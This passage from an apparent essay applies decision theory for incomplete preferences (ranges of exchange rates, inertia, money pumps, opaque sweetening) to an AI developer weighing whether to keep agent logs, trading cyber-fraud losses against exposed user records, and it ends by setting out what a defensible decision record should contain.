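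Given the findings on wording, public acceptance is also a poor test of a trade. A developer would probably cause less anger by describing the agent logs as a way to protect future victims than as a way to save $15 million a year, though the same 50,000 extra records would leak either way.

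## Choosing and keeping accounts without a common scale

A developer that can't settle on how much weight to give an exposed record still has to decide whether to keep the agent logs. It can often use a range of weights, because some proposals lower net risk, or raise it, at every weight in the range. For the rest, the developer needs a rule for deciding, and it needs to keep track of earlier decisions because several choices that each seem reasonable can add up to a bad result.

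### Preferences with gaps

Standard expected utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without this assumption. One of his theorems was false as stated. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) showed that it holds if, for example, a finite number of linear functions define the order of preference.

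Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that a set of utility functions can represent such preferences. If a person's preferences over gambles satisfy the other standard axioms, there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected value of u under gamble p. Complete preferences are the special case in which one function is enough. With several functions, one option is better than another only if none of them ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher.

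In a net-risk account, each function corresponds to a set of exchange rates that the developer considers admissible. Suppose it leaves out the mass-casualty entry and accepts any price p between $100 and $1,000 for an exposed record. Keeping the logs then has a yearly net gain of

$15 million − 50,000 × p.

The gain is $10 million at $100 a record, but at $1,000 it becomes a loss of $35 million. Neither option is better across the whole range, so the account has no ranking. The developer needs to check only the two ends of the range, because the gain falls steadily as the price rises. With three independent exchange rates, it would have to check eight combinations of high and low values.

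Any change that saves more than $1,000 per extra exposed record is better at every admissible price, and any change that saves less than $100 is worse at all of them. The logs save $300 per record, so whether they are better depends on the price.

The range may reflect one person's uncertainty about values or a disagreement within a group. Hill (2018) notes that incomplete preferences arise naturally when several people are involved. If one committee member would accept $100 per record and another would insist on $1,000, the test is effectively whether they agree about the change.

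One weakness of the method is that it turns imprecise judgements into a range with exact ends. If the committee had set the upper end at $290, the logs would have been clearly better. Nobody can explain why $1,000 is admissible and $1,001 isn't, so the developer should look closely at any verdict that a small change in either end would reverse.

A range can also cover probabilities. Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986) treats one gamble as better than another only if its expected value is higher under every probability distribution in a set. This helps with the entry left out above, the fall in mass-casualty risk. If that fall is worth between $0 and $200 million a year, the logs could produce anything from a net loss of $35 million to a net gain of $210 million, so they remain unranked.

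### Four rules for unranked changes

A developer can adopt every change that isn't clearly worse, keep the status quo unless a change is clearly better, rank the categories strictly by priority, or leave the choice to an authorised body that gives its reasons. The first three rules lead to different decisions about the same logs, and some of those decisions depend on whether the developer already has the logs.

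| Rule | Developer without logs | Developer with logs |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a change unless it is clearly worse | May start keeping them | May stop keeping them |
| Keep the status quo unless a change is clearly better | May not start | May not stop |
| Privacy always comes first | May not start | Must stop |
| Cyber losses always come first | Must start | Must continue |
| An authorised body decides | Depends on the body | Depends on the body |

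**Adopt unless clearly worse.** This rule lets a developer experiment and doesn't favor its existing practice. But it also allows changes whose net effect on risk is in doubt. A developer that wants its changes approved can argue for a wider range of weightings of the risk categories, since fewer changes are then worse under every weighting. The rule can also allow a series of changes that together increase risk in every category, as the drift example below shows.

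**One rule is to keep the status quo unless a change is clearly better.** Bewley calls this assumption inertia. Suppose a trader thinks the probability of an event is between 20% and 40%. She would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and would sell one only for more than 40 cents. Between those prices, she wouldn't trade.

Inertia also fits the experiment in which shoppers tended to keep whichever gift card they started with, traceable or not. Someone who values the privacy of her purchases at somewhere between $1 and $4 would neither give it up for $2 nor pay $2 to get it. *Choices without preferences* (2025) treats this attachment to the status quo as a rational response to incomplete preferences. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, likewise considers keeping the status quo a reasonable rule of thumb when options are incommensurate.

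Bewley claims only that inertia is consistent with rationality, and writes that "inertia is not a consequence of rationality". But a developer may have no good reason to favor its starting point. Two companies with the same evidence and values could make opposite choices about logs forever because one of them began keeping logs years ago without thinking about it.

Inertia can also block an improvement that takes two steps. Suppose that after introducing the logs, the developer could encrypt its whole data store. This would expose 55,000 fewer records a year, but it would slow investigators down and add $10 million in cyber losses. Neither step is clearly better on its own, but together they would improve on the original service in both categories, with $5 million less in cyber losses and 5,000 fewer exposed records.

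A developer can reach this improvement only if it foresees the second step and compares the whole plan with the status quo. A discussion of *Why not subagents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about agents with incomplete preferences, which have to look ahead to avoid missing such improvements.

Under a **strict priority ranking**, the developer compares options on the most important category and considers the next one only to break a tie. If privacy comes first, the developer must reject a safeguard that would prevent $1 billion in fraud if it exposes one extra record a year. Almost every change slightly alters the expected number of exposed records, so ties would be rare and the lower categories would hardly ever affect a decision.

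Strict priority doesn't leave gaps, but it violates continuity, another axiom of expected utility theory. Continuity implies that a sufficiently small chance of a terrible outcome doesn't outweigh a definite gain. If mass-casualty risk has strict priority, no chance is small enough, so the developer would have to refuse the $1 billion safeguard even if it raised the probability of such an event by one in a trillion.

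An obvious repair, applying the priority only to differences above a threshold, can make preferences circular. Suppose a developer compares two options on privacy if they differ by more than 10,000 exposed records, and on cyber losses if they don't. Version 2 of a service exposes 9,000 more records than version 1 and reduces cyber losses by $1 million. Version 3 exposes another 9,000 records and reduces losses by another $1 million. The developer prefers version 2 to version 1 and version 3 to version 2, but it prefers version 1 to version 3 because version 3 exposes 18,000 more records.

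Such a cycle allows a money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what she could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a new professor who cares about rank unless the difference in salary is large. His dean charges him $20 to exchange a full professorship for a better-paid assistant post, $20 to exchange that for an associate post, and $20 to return to the full professorship. He ends up in the post he started with, $60 poorer. The threshold therefore makes the priority rule less extreme but also inconsistent.

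When the account gives no ranking, the developer can leave the choice to an authorised body, such as a regulator or an independent board. That body may have a better claim to choose than the product team, and it states its reasons, so other people can criticise the decision. But having the authority to choose doesn't help it work out which option is better. If its members disagree about what value to put on a record, they can't rank the options any more than the developer could, and they could give equally respectable reasons for either decision.

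The body can make such reasons harder to invent by checking the prices that its decisions imply. Approving the logs implies a price of at most $300 a record, so refusing a later safeguard that saves $500 for each similar record exposed would be inconsistent. If the body refuses it anyway, it should explain how the cases differ or admit that it has changed its mind. A body that follows its own precedents would narrow the range from $100–$1,000 to $100–$300 after the first decision. This makes it more consistent, but an early decision based on little evidence can then bind later ones.

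### How acceptable changes can drift

Suppose the developer follows the first rule and adopts the logs. A year later, it considers deleting some of the data it uses to detect attacks, including data it collected before it introduced the logs. The deletion would reduce the number of exposed records by 40,000 a year and add $16 million in cyber losses.

| Stage | Cyber losses a year | Exposed records a year | Prices at which the latest change is an improvement |
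|---|---|---|---|
| Original service | $40 million | 10,000 | |
| After the first change | $25 million | 60,000 | Below $300 a record |
| After the second change | $41 million | 20,000 | Above $400 a record |

Judged alone, the second change is not clearly worse, because it produces a net loss of $12 million if each exposed record is valued at $100 but a net gain of $24 million at $1,000. The rule therefore allows both changes. Together, however, they add $1 million in cyber losses and 10,000 exposed records, so the service is worse in both categories even though neither change was clearly worse on its own.

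The last column shows the problem. The first change makes sense only if a record is worth less than $300, and the second only if it is worth more than $400. Each price is admissible, but no single price justifies both decisions. This can happen without bad faith if a security team approves the first change and a privacy team approves the second, each using a price that the company accepts.

### Money pumps and incomplete preferences

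The drift has the same structure as the bank manager's two switches between settings, and as a money pump against incomplete preferences that Gustafsson discusses. In the money pump, a person swaps A for B, then B for a slightly worse version of A, because she can't rank the two options in either swap. In the log example, A is the original service, B is the service with logs, and the worse version of A is the service after both changes.

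Philosophers use such cases to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Gustafsson concedes that the simple pump doesn't prove this, because nothing forces the person to accept both swaps. He argues that she should refuse the first as a precaution, and then constructs a series of offers in which precaution costs her money. She starts with A and receives the following offers in order, knowing all of them in advance. Accepting any of them ends the series.

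1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Pay $2 and keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B and pay $1.

If she refuses all four, she keeps A for free. But suppose she still can't rank A and B when these small payments are included, and she works backwards. At the fourth offer, she might accept B minus $1. At the third, she should therefore accept B, since refusing could leave her with B minus $1 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to B. The second offer is then effectively a choice between A minus $2 and B, which she can't rank, so she might pay the $2. She therefore pays $1 at the first offer to keep A and avoid that risk.

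*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reply similar to Broome's answer about the bank manager's switches. The person can adopt a policy of never choosing an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. For example, after refusing to pay $1, she won't pay $2, and after refusing B, she won't accept B minus $1. She can then safely refuse every offer. The post argues that if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this policy never requires her to act against a preference. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* also concludes that people with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time.

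Gustafsson assumes that only the options still available should affect a choice. Once the person has given up A, the fact that she could have kept it is, in his view, no reason to refuse a worse version of A now. This is a reasonable challenge to the policy, and its success depends on whether a rational person may consider what she has already turned down.

A developer can often avoid the dispute. If it can delete the logs and restore its old settings, the original service is still an option at the second decision. That service is better in both categories than the result of the second change, so the developer can reject the change without giving any weight to the past. The philosophical objection matters more when the developer can't go back, for instance because it has published a model's weights.

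### What it costs to compare with the original baseline

The developer can block the drift by adding up its changes and comparing the running total with the original service. After the first change, the total is −$15 million and +50,000 records, which isn't clearly worse. The second change would bring the total to +$1 million and +10,000 records, which is worse at every admissible price, so the developer rejects that change. US reactor owners track the cumulative effect of their changes in a similar way.

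Comparing the running total with the baseline should supplement the test of each change, not replace it. Suppose an earlier update cut cyber losses by $30 million with no side effects. A later change that added $20 million in losses and had no benefit would still leave the total $10 million better than the baseline. Without a separate test of each change, developers could use earlier improvements to justify new harms.

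Even the two checks together miss some drift. Through another series of unranked changes, the developer could reach $26 million in losses and 61,000 exposed records. This is worse in both categories than the service after the first change, though not clearly worse than the original service. To catch such cases, the developer has to compare each proposal with every earlier version it could have kept. The arithmetic is easy, but it requires comparable estimates for all those versions.

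Keeping the estimates comparable takes the most work. If fraud doubles across the whole economy, the original service might cause $80 million in losses today instead of $40 million. Comparing today's losses with the old $40 million figure would wrongly attribute the economy-wide increase to the developer's changes. The developer therefore has to keep estimating how a service it no longer runs would perform now, and these estimates become more speculative every year.

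The check also makes a developer's options depend on its history. Another developer might have $25 million in losses and 60,000 exposed records because its service has always kept logs. It would be allowed to adopt the second change and the first developer would not, even though their current services are identical. That looks arbitrary if only the users affected today are considered. The best justification is practical, since the fixed baseline stops the drift.

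Under inertia, the developer would have rejected the logs, which would have prevented the drift without any of these estimates. If every accepted change is better at every admissible price, so is their sum, as long as the estimates remain accurate and the effects are additive. But the developer would also miss many opportunities. Inertia therefore makes most sense for changes that are hard to reverse, while a developer could try reversible ones under the looser rule and watch the running total. The logs are only partly reversible, since the developer can stop keeping them but can't recall records that have already leaked.

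### Opaque sweetening

Uncertainty about outcomes creates another puzzle, which Caspar Hare introduced in *Take the sugar* (2010). Suppose a person can't rank two prizes, A and B. A coin toss decided which prize went in the left box and which in the right, and she doesn't know the result. Somebody then adds a dollar to the left box. Hare calls the dollar a sweetening, and it is opaque because the person can't see which prize it accompanies.

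The left box gives her the same chances of A and B as the right box, plus a dollar, so it seems that she should take it. But she knows that however the coin landed, seeing the contents would leave her without a preference. If the left box holds A, her choice is between A plus a dollar and B, which she can't rank. If it holds B, her choice is between B plus a dollar and A, which she can't rank either.

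A developer could face this choice between data centres in two countries. One country will soon require the developer to keep agent logs for 30 days and the other will forbid this, but nobody knows which, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The first data centre has slightly better security, which would reduce cyber losses by $100,000 a year.

| What happens | First data centre | Second data centre |
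|---|---|---|
| First country requires logs | $24.9 million, 60,000 records | $40 million, 10,000 records |
| Second country requires logs | $39.9 million, 10,000 records | $25 million, 60,000 records |

The expected harm is $100,000 lower at the first data centre, whatever the price of a record. But within each row, neither centre ranks above the other if the price can be anywhere from $100 to $1,000. A developer that follows inertia and already uses the second centre would therefore move if it compared expected harm, but stay if it compared outcomes row by row.

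Philosophers disagree about which comparison should decide the choice. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) defends choosing the option with better odds, even when some outcomes are incomparable. Bales, Cohen and Handfield support the opposing view, that she may take either box, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues that no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy every constraint that seems plausible.

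A developer that ranks options by whether every admissible weighting agrees has already committed to choosing the first data centre, since every weighting favours it. That seems right here, because the extra security costs nothing and affects no one's chances of a worse outcome. But the developer should decide how to treat such cases before it knows which answer it would like, and should record the outcomes in each scenario as well as their average.

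### What a defensible record contains

A record can't supply a missing exchange rate, but it can let other people check whether a decision followed from what the developer knew and valued at the time. For the logs, with invented ranges for the first two entries, it might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for the 30-day logs |
|---|---|
| Separate entries | Cyber losses: −$15 million a year. Exposed records: +50,000 a year. Mass-casualty event: −1 in a million a year |
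| Ranges | Cyber losses: a fall of $8 million to $22 million. Exposed records: a rise of 20,000 to 90,000. Mass-casualty event: a fall of 0 to 20 in a million |
| Admissible exchange rates | $100 to $1,000 per exposed record, with reasons for both ends. No rate for mass-casualty events |
| Excluded trades | No increase in mass-casualty risk in return for financial savings. No logging of medical or legal conversations in return for lower fraud losses |
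| Cumulative totals | Since the original service: −$15 million and +50,000 records |

Keeping the entries separate lets a reader with different values redo the calculation. Listing the ranges for the facts separately from the range of prices also shows whether the developer needs better evidence or a decision about values. With the facts at their central estimates, changing the price moves the result from a gain of $10 million to a loss of $35 million. With the price fixed at $300, uncertainty about the facts moves it from a gain of $16 million to a loss of $19 million.

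The developer should fix the exchange rates and excluded trades, like its risk categories, before it sees the estimates. For each excluded trade, it should also state what evidence of an increase in risk would trigger the exclusion, because a rule such as "no increase in mass-casualty risk" would have the same problem as strict priority if it covered every conceivable increase.

Cumulative totals need a dated baseline and a list of the changes they include. When the developer revises an old estimate, it should keep the previous figure and explain the revision, because an unexplained correction to the baseline could make a rejected change acceptable. It should also keep the estimates for changes it rejected, since a later proposal may be worse than one of them.

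The record should state the rule the developer used for unranked changes and who made the decision. If a board approved the logs, the board should give its reasons and the price per record that its approval implies.
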